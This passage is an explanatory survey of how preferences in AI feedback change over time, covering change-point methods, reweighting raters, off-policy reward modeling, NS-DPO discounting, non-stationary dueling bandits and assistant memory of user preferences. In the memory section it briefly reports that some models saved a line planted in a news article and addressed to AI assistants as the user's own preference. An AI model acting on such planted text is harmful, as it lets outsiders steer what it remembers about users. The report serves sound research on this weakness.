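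Han and Lee prove that the estimated number of change points and their relative positions converge to the true values as the record grows, provided that every segment contains enough comparisons of each pair and the features vary enough to separate their effects. In simulations with ten options, five features and 700 comparisons between changes, their method found the right number of changes in 96% of trials, compared with 60% for the method of Li and colleagues, which ignores features. With 50 options and 2,000 comparisons between changes, the two methods were right in 97% and 95% of trials. Han and Lee's method also did better when there were no features, at 98% compared with 85% in the smallest setting. They suggest that Li and colleagues' method is sensitive to tuning when data are scarce, which would explain why it did worse here than in the tests in its original paper.

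Both papers apply their methods to professional basketball, treating each game from 1980 to 2016 as a comparison between two of 24 teams. The older method finds seven change points and the newer one finds nine. Five of these match to within a season. Both papers link the dates to famous events, such as Michael Jordan's retirement in 1998, but these links are weak evidence that the change points are real, because the sport has enough famous events to match almost any date. The true number of changes is also unknown.

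Basketball teams play each other repeatedly, but in preference data most language model answers appear in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer. The methods therefore suit a fixed set of repeated comparisons. For ordinary feedback, a developer would have to drop α and rely on features alone, which neither paper tests.

Both methods also work on a completed record. *Dueling bandit* algorithms, which learn what people prefer by choosing which pairs of options to show them, must detect changes as they happen. One algorithm in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) alternates between ordinary learning and a detection phase, in which it collects new choices on selected pairs and restarts learning if those choices have shifted.

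### Why gradual drift is harder to find

Tastes may change gradually rather than at a single change point, which is assumed for convenience. Suppose the share choosing the warmer answer falls from 60% to 50% over ten months, one point a month. With 385 choices a month, a test comparing one month with the next has about a 6% chance of raising an alarm, barely above the 5% chance if nothing were changing. A developer who compares each month only with the one before could miss the entire fall.

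If the first month stays the baseline, the difference builds up, and by the last month the test has the usual 80% power. Fitting a straight line through all eleven monthly figures raises that to about 99%, because it also uses the months in between. However, a line works well only if the drift is fairly steady. If a share fell and then recovered, the fitted line could have a slope of zero.

Methods that look for jumps can also misdescribe a slow change. In an experiment in *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022), two standard change-point methods reported a single change near the midpoint of a gradual transition, much later than a model designed to detect the onset. A developer who relied on that date would treat comparisons from the first half of the transition as reflecting the old preferences. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes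 from execution traces* (2020) reports a related problem in records of how companies carry out their work. Its method looks for the start and end of a gradual change, and sometimes misses the change altogether because both points are indistinct.

### Changes in raters and requests

An alarm shows that the data have changed, but the cause may be a different mix of raters. Suppose newcomers to AI choose the warmer answer 70% of the time and experienced users choose it 40% of the time. If newcomers make up two thirds of the raters in spring and one third in autumn, the overall share falls from 60% to 50% although nobody has changed their mind.

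Reweighting corrects for this. Each autumn answer gets a weight equal to its group's share of the raters in spring divided by its share in autumn. Newcomers' answers count double, experienced users' answers count half, and the autumn figure returns to 60%. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, since 385 answers weighted like this carry about as much information as 257 unweighted ones. It also works only for characteristics that the developer has recorded. If the new raters differ in patience and nobody measured it, part of the false change will remain.

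The same calculation works for requests. In the earlier example, requests for facts grew from half of the total to three quarters. Weighting each request for facts by 2/3 and each request for comfort by 2 restores the original mixture. If the people using the assistant, or their reasons for using it, have really changed, the developer may still need to retrain, but the old comparisons remain valid once reweighted.

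Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence of a change in preferences than reweighting does. In Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own request, see two answers, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen and colleagues studied only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, "both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes, and its share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

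They then examined other explanations:

- **Requests.** With controls for language, coding, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty, the rise was 1.63 points a month. On easy English requests it was 1.30.
- **How the site ran the models.** A fixed model can still receive new hidden instructions or a new length limit. Among models whose answers kept a stable length, which makes such changes less likely, the rise was 1.16 points.
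- **The website.** Within the periods between changes to the voting page, the rise was between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on how finely the researchers divided the periods.
- **The mix of voters.** When they compared each voter with the same voter at other times, the rise was 1.90 points. First-time voters also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

A changing pool of voters can't explain a rise within the same voter, so the evidence suggests higher standards or closer scrutiny. But the study identifies voters by internet address, which several people may share. It also lacks the text of the requests, so people might have asked harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed. Reusing saved requests and answers, as in the fixed set of comparisons, would rule this out.

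The result also shows a weakness in monitoring only comparisons. If people become equally dissatisfied with both answers, the Bradley-Terry probability stays the same. Seventeen of the eighteen models with enough votes showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. A developer who tracked only which answer won would have missed this rise in 2024, while one who tracked approval might have concluded that the models were getting worse.

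Developers can use unchanged reference models to distinguish a change in raters' standards from a change in the model being judged. For each of the eighteen models, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. For an assistant that does change, a developer can have raters judge it alongside an old, frozen version. If approval of both versions falls, the raters' standards have probably risen. If only approval of the current version falls, the assistant is the more likely cause.

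### When only the system's outputs have moved

Sometimes raters and requests stay the same, but training changes the answers and the reward model judges the new ones badly. To detect this, the developer can collect fresh choices on two sets of answer pairs, one from the original data and one from the current system. If the reward model still predicts choices on the old pairs but fails on the new ones, the outputs have changed. If it also fails on the old pairs, preferences or raters have changed. The new pairs may also be closer calls, so several raters should judge some of them, because even a perfect reward model would often be wrong where raters disagree.

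A reward model that can't match human preferences everywhere will match them best on the kind of answers it learned from. Even unlimited comparisons of the original model's answers don't correct this, because the reward model still fits those answers better than the new ones. The obvious remedy is to buy comparisons of the new answers. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a remedy that reuses the old comparisons, which are "off-policy" because they came from a different policy than the one in training.

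Importance weighting shifts the fit towards answers that the current policy is likely to give. Each old comparison gets the weight

w = [π_new(chosen) × π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

where π is the probability that a policy produces the answer to that request. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to give the chosen answer and half as likely to give the rejected one, the comparison has a weight of 1.5. The developer multiplies each comparison's usual loss by its weight and refits the reward model.

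The full ratio also includes the probability of the request and the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. Ackermann and colleagues can leave both out because they are the same before and after, so they cancel. This holds only if neither requests nor preferences have changed. If preferences have also changed, the weighted reward model will learn what people used to think of the kind of answers the system now gives.

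The weights can also vary enormously. When the policy has moved far, a few old comparisons may dominate the fit, and the bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. In their experiments with language models, the researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014, so most comparisons count almost equally. They also refitted the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples, each time making the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

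When summarising online posts, a small language model trained in the standard way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. This rose to 71.4% with one corrected refit and 73.6% with two. The gains were smaller on a chatbot task, where the same model went from 21.3% to 25.3% after one refit and 24.5% after two.

The weights may account for little of the improvement. In a separate run on the summarising task, standard training reached 59.6% and the method with one refit reached 68.6%. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty, while keeping the original reward model, gave 67.5%. Each version was run only once, so the remaining 1.1 points could be chance. Weighting seems to matter more in a two-dimensional toy problem where the researchers used the weights at full strength. Standard training stalled on that problem, while the corrected version came close to the best possible policy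 in three rounds.

A larger reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results in most of these experiments, and the language model GPT-4.1 nano did so in one more. Because a fixed judge's preferences can't drift, the experiments isolate the case in which only the outputs change. They don't show how well the correction works with human raters, who are noisier and may change their standards during the same months. The method also needs the probability that the original policy gave to each answer, which a developer may not have if the old comparisons come from several models or from another company's models.

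## Re-estimating preferences from dated feedback

When people's preferences have changed, a developer has to estimate them again and decide how much of the old feedback to keep. Old comparisons help average out noise, but they record what people used to want.

Averaging a drifting quantity shows the trade-off. Suppose the approval weight on warmth moves steadily by v per step, and each step gives one measurement of it with noise variance s². The developer averages the latest w measurements. Noise adds s²/w to the expected squared error. The measurements are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags by about vw/2, and drift adds the square of that lag:

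expected squared error ≈ s²/w + v²w²/4

The mean squared error is smallest at w = (2s²/v²)^(1/3). With s = 1 and v = 0.02, the best window is about 17 measurements and the error is 0.088. A window of 5 gives 0.20, almost all from noise, and a window of 100 gives 1.01, almost all from drift. The window of 100 is also the most misleading, because the usual standard error measures only noise and would be 0.1, when the estimate is typically off by about 1.

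The formula also applies to the earlier example, in which the share of raters choosing the warmer answer falls from 60% to 50% over ten months, with 385 answers a month. The best window is about 900 answers, or a little over two months, and gives an estimate that is typically off by 2.0 percentage points. Using only the last month gives an error of 2.6 points, and using all ten months gives 5.1. If the share fell eight times more slowly, the best window would be four times as long. The formula assumes steady drift, so after a large sudden change, the developer gets a better estimate by finding when the change happened and using all the answers collected since then.

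*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes two alternatives to a sliding window. Restarting discards all data at set intervals. Discounting keeps all data but multiplies a measurement's weight by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of its age. In the example with s = 1 and v = 0.02, a discount factor of about 0.89 does as well as the best window. Wang and colleagues add that discounting can do better than restarting in practice when drift is gradual. Just after a restart, the developer has almost no data, even if preferences have barely moved.

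### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applied discounting to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that skips the reward model. They call their method non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. It starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which scores depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at step t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

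The developer wants the scores at the current step, T. Past choices depended on past scores, but NS-DPO fits the current scores to all of them and gives the older choices less weight:

loss = sum over comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × [−log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))]

Here t is the step at which a rater made the comparison and γ is the discount factor. A comparison from the latest step counts in full. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much, and one from 50 steps earlier counts 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary loss.

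DPO then replaces each score with a quantity computed from the policy itself:

r(answer, T) = β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the request

where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is the price in the KL penalty. This relation holds for the policy that best balances score against penalty. The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The scores then differ by 0.14, which gives a predicted 53% chance that a rater picks the chosen answer. Lowering the loss therefore changes the policy directly.

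Each comparison pushes the policy towards the chosen answer, and the push is stronger when the policy ranks the rejected answer higher. A policy that has begun to learn the new preferences will do this on outdated pairs, so those pairs push hardest in ordinary DPO. NS-DPO multiplies each push by the comparison's weight, which weakens the outdated ones. It requires a date for each comparison but hardly any extra computation.

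### What the regret bound requires

Son and colleagues split the error in the estimated preferences into two parts that match the two terms in the window formula. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy choices, and tracking error comes from relying on past choices, which reflect past preferences.

Their bound on tracking error depends on the variation budget B, an upper limit on how far the preference parameters move in total:

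‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

where θ_t is the list of parameters at step t and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Stronger discounting lowers this bound. It also leaves less usable data, and the analysis accounts for that by multiplying both kinds of error by a factor that grows with √(T(1 − γ)). To balance the two effects, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − (B / (dT))^(1/2)

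where d is the number of features that describe an answer. The regret is the expected score lost by using the trained policy instead of the best policy for current preferences. With n comparisons, they bound it by a quantity of order

d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The result applies to log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features and only the weights change. A whole language model doesn't work like this, but one in which only the last layer is trained comes close. The features and weights must have limited size, and the reference model's answers must vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. The number of comparisons at each step must stay between a minimum and a maximum. The mixture of requests must stay the same over time, and the developer must know B.

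Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods need four times as many when preferences are fixed. Because the number of comparisons per step is limited, a larger dataset must also cover a longer period. The bound therefore shrinks only if total drift, B, grows much more slowly than the length of the period, T. If preferences keep moving at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to T and the bound gets worse.

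The bound also can't hold for every change that the assumptions allow. If preferences stay fixed while the developer collects data, then reverse just before the policy goes into use, no comparison reflects the new preferences, so a longer record can't reveal them. But B is the size of that single reversal however long the record is, so the bound still falls towards zero as n grows. The proof in effect averages the drift over the whole period, which is reasonable for gradual drift but not for a late jump.

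### A test with a known answer

Son and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices among 16 answers, described by eight features. The simulation had 100 steps with 20 comparisons each. For the first 33 steps the parameters were (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Over the next 33 they changed gradually to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and then stayed there. The test was to predict preferences at step 101.

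Here the variation budget can be worked out. Each of the four pairs of parameters moves a quarter of the way round a circle of radius 1, a distance of π/2. Combining the four gives √4 × π/2, or about 3.14. With d = 8 and T = 100, the formula gives

γ = 1 − (3.14 / 800)^(1/2) ≈ 0.94

At that value, a comparison loses half its weight about every 11 steps. Roughly 89% of the total weight falls on the last 34 steps, which come after the preferences have settled.

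In the experiment, NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the test preferences correctly for any discount factor between 0.5 and 0.97, and the formula's value lies well inside that range. As the discount factor approached 1, NS-DPO behaved more like ordinary DPO, which did worst. A sliding window of 33 steps, which left out nearly all the outdated data, reached similar accuracy but took more training. Longer windows included conflicting comparisons and were less accurate.

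This tolerance may not carry over to language models. At γ = 0.5, the total weight equals that of only about 40 fresh comparisons, which was evidently enough to estimate eight parameters whose values had been stable for some time. There would be less room for error if the policy had more to learn or the preferences were still changing.

### Tests on a language model

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on three datasets whose preferences changed over 100 steps. They measured how often the ranking of held-out pairs by the model's implied scores matched the latest preferences.

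One dataset used survey questions about global issues. The preferences came from the United States for the first third of the period and from Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third, with a gradual blend between them. The researchers kept only answers whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored dates. Writing the date into each request so that the model could learn the pattern made no meaningful difference.

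In another dataset, one reward model supplied the preferences until step 51, 66 or 81, and a different one supplied them from then on. The researchers chose comparisons so that the two models disagreed on 50% to 100% of them. With disagreement of up to 70%, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about the same. NS-DPO's advantage was largest, up to 20 percentage points, when disagreement was high and a late switch left few comparisons with the new preferences. When there was no switch, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, so discounting did no visible harm.

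The last dataset moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points when this happened gradually. For the versions with a sudden switch, the researchers calculated the discount factor from the date of the switch:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − step of the switch)

A switch at step 80 gives 0.77. These results show how well discounting can work when its main setting is chosen using the date of the switch, which a real developer would usually have to discover.

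All this drift was simulated, and nobody in these datasets changed their mind. Switching countries replaced the entire population, and switching reward models reversed at least half of the preferences at once. Measured changes in real people's choices have been much smaller, both in the kidney study in *Moral Change or Noise?* and in the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes that picked a winner. With drift that slow, a method with a short memory would discard mostly valid data. Reward models also give more consistent judgements than people do, so the simulations understate how much old comparisons help average out the noise in human judgements.

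A single discount factor also reduces the weight of every comparison at the same rate as it ages. The plain-language summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives the example of asking how good language models are at mathematics, which has a different answer in 2025 than in 2020. The facts changed, but people presumably wanted an accurate answer in both years. Old judgements on that question are useless now, even though equally old judgements about a geometry proof are still valid. Discounting can also fail when a preference returns. If tastes are seasonal, last December's comparisons may be more useful this December than those from July. Son and colleagues suggest weighting comparisons by their distance from a chosen date, which helps only if the developer already knows which dates resemble the present.

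B is rarely known, so a developer can choose the discount factor by testing several values. The developer holds back the most recent comparisons, trains a model on the rest with each value, and keeps the value whose model best predicts the held-back choices. With 1,000 held-back comparisons, a measured accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the test can rule out bad values but can't distinguish a discount factor of 0.94 from 0.95. The test also doesn't show why preferences changed. If the assistant caused the change, discounting makes the next version adopt the new preferences sooner.

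### Learning while acting

NS-DPO learns from feedback that has already been collected. An assistant can also keep learning while people use it, but then its answers determine what feedback it receives. If it stops offering an option that people once disliked, no new comparison can show that they have come to like it.

Dueling bandit algorithms are designed for this problem. In each round, the algorithm shows two of K options and observes which one the user prefers. An option's shortfall is the best option's chance of beating it, minus 50%. The regret for the round is the average shortfall of the two options shown, so it is zero when the algorithm shows the best option twice.

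Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, use an example with two options to explain why the benchmark has to change over time. A always beats B in the first half of the period, and B always beats A in the second. An algorithm that shows only A for 1,000 rounds has no regret compared with the best fixed choice, because either option, used throughout, would win half of the time. But B beats A in each of the last 500 rounds, and each of those rounds adds 0.5 to the algorithm's dynamic regret, which is the loss compared with the best option at each moment. Its total dynamic regret is 250.

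No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low if preferences change without limit, so the guarantees depend on how much preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures. S is the number of times any win probability changes. V is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any win probability since the previous round. If A's chance of beating B falls from 60% to 50%, V is 0.1 whether the fall takes one round or a thousand, but S is 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. V is therefore better suited to gradual changes, while S suits abrupt ones.

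Over T rounds, their algorithm's regret grows, apart from logarithms, in proportion to

- √(S·K·T) for abrupt changes
- V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for continuous changes

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case. With 10 options and a million rounds, ten abrupt changes give a regret of about 10,000, or 0.01 per round, and a V of 10 gives about 46,000. These figures leave out constants, so they show how regret scales and are not predictions.

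The average loss per round goes to zero if preferences eventually settle down, but not if they keep changing at the same rate. With ten options and one abrupt change every 100,000 rounds, the average loss stays at about 0.01 per round however long the algorithm runs, because it has to relearn the preferences after every change.

The algorithm runs two copies of a simpler algorithm, and each copy picks one of the two options shown. Each copy keeps a weight for every option, usually picks options with high weights, and raises the weight of an option that wins. The increase is larger for options the copy rarely picks, to make up for testing them less often. To cope with change, both copies also give every option a small share of the total weight in each round. Without this, an option that had lost for 500,000 rounds would have almost no weight and could take a very long time to recover.

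The algorithm reaches these rates only if the developer knows in advance how much preferences will change and sets its parameters using S or V. If S is unknown, the guarantee for abrupt changes weakens to S√(KT), or about 32,000 in the same example. In Saha and Gupta's simulations of changing preferences, an older algorithm with no guarantee on dynamic regret did nearly as well as theirs, so the stronger worst-case guarantee may matter little in milder conditions.

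### Restarting without knowing how often preferences change

Periodic restarts involve much the same trade-off as the sliding window. Suppose the algorithm starts afresh every H rounds, and preferences drift by a total of P over T rounds. Learning from scratch adds regret of roughly √H per block, or T/√H over all T/H blocks. Treating preferences as fixed within a block adds up to H times the drift in that block, or up to HP in total. The best H is proportional to (T/P)^(2/3), which makes the regret proportional to P^(1/3)·T^(2/3). *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) derives a bound of this form for a recommender system, with an extra factor for the number of features. Ignoring that factor, the best schedule for a million rounds with P = 10 is a restart about every 2,200 rounds. Choosing this schedule, too, requires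 knowing P.

ANACONDA avoids the problem by using the results of its comparisons to decide when to restart. It begins with all K options as candidates and compares random pairs of them. It eliminates a candidate once another option has beaten that candidate by a wide enough total margin over any stretch of rounds. An eliminated option may improve, so the algorithm brings every option back for testing at random times and for periods of varying length. Short tests can catch large changes quickly, and occasional long ones can catch small changes. Once the algorithm has eliminated every option, none has stayed good throughout, so it starts again from scratch.

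For a fixed number of options, its regret grows in proportion to √(S*·T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S* counts only changes in which option is best. The developer doesn't need to know S* in advance, and S* can be far smaller than S. In one of Kleine Buening and Saha's examples, the first option beats each of the other two 55% of the time in every round, but the preference between those two reverses each round, so S grows by one every round while S* stays at zero.

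Counting how often the best option changes only works if a best option exists, meaning one that would beat each of the others more than half the time. A population can lack such an option even if every person in it has a clear ranking. If a third of people rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

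*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* gives a simpler rule for cases where only the better of the two options counts, such as when a user reads both answers and uses the better one. The current champion faces one challenger at a time, and the first to reach a target number of wins is champion for the next match. The target rises each time the champion defends its place, which makes an established champion hard to dislodge by luck. If the best option always wins at least 60% of its comparisons, the first match goes to 67 wins, and a champion with nine straight victories plays to about 170. A new champion starts again with short matches, so the algorithm adapts faster after a change.

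*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* proves that the expected regret of this rule grows only with the logarithm of T for a given number of changes. The developer doesn't need to know T or the number of changes, but must know the smallest margin by which the best option wins in order to set the target. The constants are also large, so with ten options, ten stable periods and a 60% win rate, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret until about three million rounds have passed.

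### Changes that an algorithm can't safely ignore

Some changes in the best option hardly matter, because they are small or soon reversed. Ideally, only significant shifts would add to an algorithm's regret, which is how far its choices fall short of the best option in total. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) define an option as having significant regret over a stretch of rounds if its total regret there is at least √(K × the length of the stretch), where K is the number of options. A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret over some stretch since the last significant shift. Until then, at least one option is safe to keep using, even if it is rarely the best.

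They show that an algorithm can't always find the safe option. In their example, a coin toss in each round selects one of two sets of preferences among options 1, 2 and 3:

| Comparison | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 1 wins slightly more than half the time | 2 wins slightly more than half the time |
| 2 against 3 | 2 wins slightly more than half the time | 3 wins slightly more than half the time |
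| 1 against 3 | 1 always wins | 3 always wins |

Option 2 is safe because it is always nearly as good as the best. Choosing option 1 or 3 adds 0.5 to the regret in about half of all rounds. But the coin tosses are hidden from the algorithm, and over many tosses each option wins about half its comparisons with any other. The data would look the same if option 1 were the safe one. No algorithm can therefore do well in every such case, and Suk and Agarwal prove that the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least T/8, or 125,000 over a million rounds, even though no significant shift ever happens.

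An algorithm can track only the significant shifts if preferences always meet two conditions. Suppose A ranks above B and B above C. First, A's margin over C must be at least as large as the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. Second, it must be no larger than the sum of those two margins. The coin example breaks the second condition because 1 beats 3 by the largest possible margin while the margins between neighbours are tiny. Under both conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret proportional to √(K·L·T), ignoring logarithmic factors, without knowing L, the number of significant shifts.

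The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions, so the impossibility result doesn't apply where that model describes preferences well. It may not describe a mixed population, such as the three groups with circular majorities. For such a population, an algorithm that assumes both conditions hold could miss changes that matter.

### Bandit results from 2026

Much of the theory on drift comes from linear bandits, in which an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features and the weights change over time. The path length P is the total distance the weights move. Wang and colleagues recount that early papers on windows, discounting and restarts all claimed regret of order P^(1/3)·T^(2/3), the best rate possible, but later work found a gap in the proofs. The repaired proofs gave only P^(1/4)·T^(3/4). For a million rounds and P = 10, that is about 56,000 instead of 22,000, ignoring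 constants and the number of features. Wang and colleagues simplified the analysis of discounting and extended the P^(1/4)·T^(3/4) rate to models of yes-or-no feedback, for which the earlier guarantee was weaker.

In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) recovered the better rate for problems in which the available options change from round to round. This matters for an assistant because every request calls for different answers. With changing options, the best choice can differ in each round even when preferences are fixed, so an algorithm can't look for a single best option in each block. Their method restarts at the beginning of each block and treats drift within the block as a small error in the model of rewards. It uses a learning algorithm whose regret grows only in proportion to that error and that doesn't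 need the size of the error as an input. The developer still has to know P to set the block length.

If P is unknown, a second bandit algorithm can choose among several block lengths or discount factors. It tries one for a while and increasingly selects those that yield the most reward. Hu and colleagues note that this adds to the regret. In older results for sliding windows, the extra term was of order T^(3/4), which can outweigh the gain from the better rate when drift is small.

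Computation was another obstacle. Most discounted methods refit their model to all past data in every round, so each round takes more work as data accumulate. Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, keep only a current estimate and a matrix that summarises how much information the discounted data contain about each feature. The algorithm updates both with each new response and can then discard the response. Memory and computation per round stay constant, and the regret for yes-or-no rewards still grows as P^(1/4)·T^(3/4). The method learns from responses to single options, such as a thumbs-up, and not from comparisons.

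*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) covers comparisons between settings on a continuous scale, such as an assistant's warmth and accuracy. The algorithm picks a random direction, shows the user one setting slightly to each side of the current one, and moves towards the one the user prefers. A single comparison is a very rough guide, but the errors average out over many rounds. The user's choice is almost random if the two settings are too close together, but if they are too far apart, users see settings that are noticeably worse than the best one.

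Their dynamic regret grows in proportion to T^(3/4)·√(1 + P/D), where P is now the distance the best setting moves and D is the width of the range of settings. The developer doesn't need to know P, because the algorithm runs several versions suited to different speeds of drift, updates them all from the same comparison, and favours those that do best. The algorithm does require a value for how strongly a small difference in quality affects people's choices, which the developer can't infer from the choices alone.

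The guarantees of Hu, Lee, Lu and their colleagues all assume that the algorithm's choices don't affect how preferences change. An assistant whose answers change what people want breaks that assumption.

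## Following one user whose preferences change

An assistant that talks with one person for months can adapt its answers to them without retraining. It keeps a memory, usually short written notes about the user, and adds the relevant notes to the model's input before answering.

Suppose a user mentions loving steak and later gives up meat. The assistant has to extract the user's preferences from the conversation, store them, update or retire them when they change, retrieve them when they are relevant, and act on them. If any of these steps fails, the assistant can end up still suggesting steak recipes.

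A user may state a change in preference explicitly, as in "I no longer eat meat", or imply it by mentioning something else. A diagnosis of coeliac disease rules out ordinary bread, even if the user never mentions bread. A new job with night shifts might make quick recipes more welcome, but the user may still enjoy cooking slowly. The assistant has to judge how strongly each event supports the inferred change.

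### What goes into memory

Real users often reveal preferences indirectly, while simulated ones tend to spell them out. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested memory on 2,500 dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each preference in a dialogue, models had to record the user's words, a category, a confidence level, and whether the preference was explicit or implicit. The models were unreliable at extracting traits users had only hinted at.

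In the updating test, the models received existing records and a new dialogue, and had to keep, add to or modify the records. Even the strongest models reached a performance ceiling. The test used real histories, but GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues to call for particular kinds of update, and people then checked them. The test therefore shows how models handle an update against a realistic background, but not how real users reveal that they have changed.

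An assistant can also store things the user never said. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a news article containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's preference every time. Role-play poses a similar risk. AlpsBench includes a middle-aged professional who once played a student, and an assistant writing this user's résumé should leave out the student's details.

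The format of a record affects how well the assistant can revise it. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives each record a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status separates three kinds of message that a true-or-false label would not distinguish. "I never said I was vegetarian" is a correction, so the record was always wrong. "I've started eating meat again" is a preference update, so the record was right until now. "Stop bringing up my diet" restricts the use of a record that may still be true.

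Recording the context in which each preference applies also keeps an assistant from mistaking a change of context for a change of preference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built CUPID, a benchmark of 756 interaction histories in which users' preferences depend on context. For example, someone may want short answers at work and long ones about a hobby. If the assistant stores only the latest preference, it will overwrite a correct record each time the user switches between the two.

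Updating one record is often not enough, because the assistant may have drawn conclusions from it. If the assistant once noted that a steakhouse would suit the user's anniversary, deleting "loves steak" leaves that note in place. *STALE*, a benchmark for outdated memories, found that models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. *MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, also tests for this, and for whether a system recognises that an old answer has become uncertain.

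One remedy is to store each conclusion with the reasons for it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), a language model recorded which memories materially supported each new conclusion. After a correction, following those links found only about half of the conclusions that descended from the corrected fact, but 95–100% of the ones that were out of date. *MemShift* (2026) scores detection and repair separately, however, and finds that detecting outdated conclusions helps only to the extent that the system can repair them.

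### When the user states the change

Even when a user states a change outright, the old preference usually remains in the conversation, and the model may return to it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this error "stale binding" in *When Context Changes*. For example, if a user switches from a gluten-free diet to a Mediterranean one and the model is then asked about their diet, answering "gluten-free" is stale binding. Answering with their taste in music would be a different error.

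In a simple version of the test, a variable changes value several times and the model must give the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect on long texts in which the value never changed, but it made more errors as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 gave an old value of the right variable.

Even when Qwen answered with an old preference, its internal activations still encoded the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to those activations, to identify the current preference in dialogues about meals, music and learning styles. For those outdated answers, the probe gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8%, out of 21 candidates.

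They trace the error to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier parts of the text as it writes. In their simplified one-layer model, the weight on each value is proportional to e^(score). If the current value's score is one point higher than that of a single old value, the current value gets 73% of the attention. If there are four old values with the lower score, they get 60% together, so the model is more likely to copy an old value even though the current one outweighs each of them. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors in several families of open models.

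Stronger models handle simple changes well. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly in texts with 256 old values. Logs of warehouse and software operations were harder, with 2,048 steps that each depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's other attempts ran out of space. Both were right in all 40 cases when given a summary of the final state. Few people change their tastes in such intricate ways, so these failures matter more for an assistant managing a complicated project than for one remembering a user's diet.

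A later mention of an old preference can be ambiguous. In one experiment, the user switched preferences and then mentioned the old one again shortly before the question. Qwen answered with the old preference 75.5–94.5% of the time. But Guo and colleagues note that the user might have meant to return to the old preference. Someone who says "visual works best for me" after switching to reading may have switched back.

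When the researchers marked the later mention as historical, the error rate fell to 25.5%, so many of the original errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous wording. In a follow-up with identical messages, moving the clearly historical mention closer to the question still raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position.

### When an event implies the change

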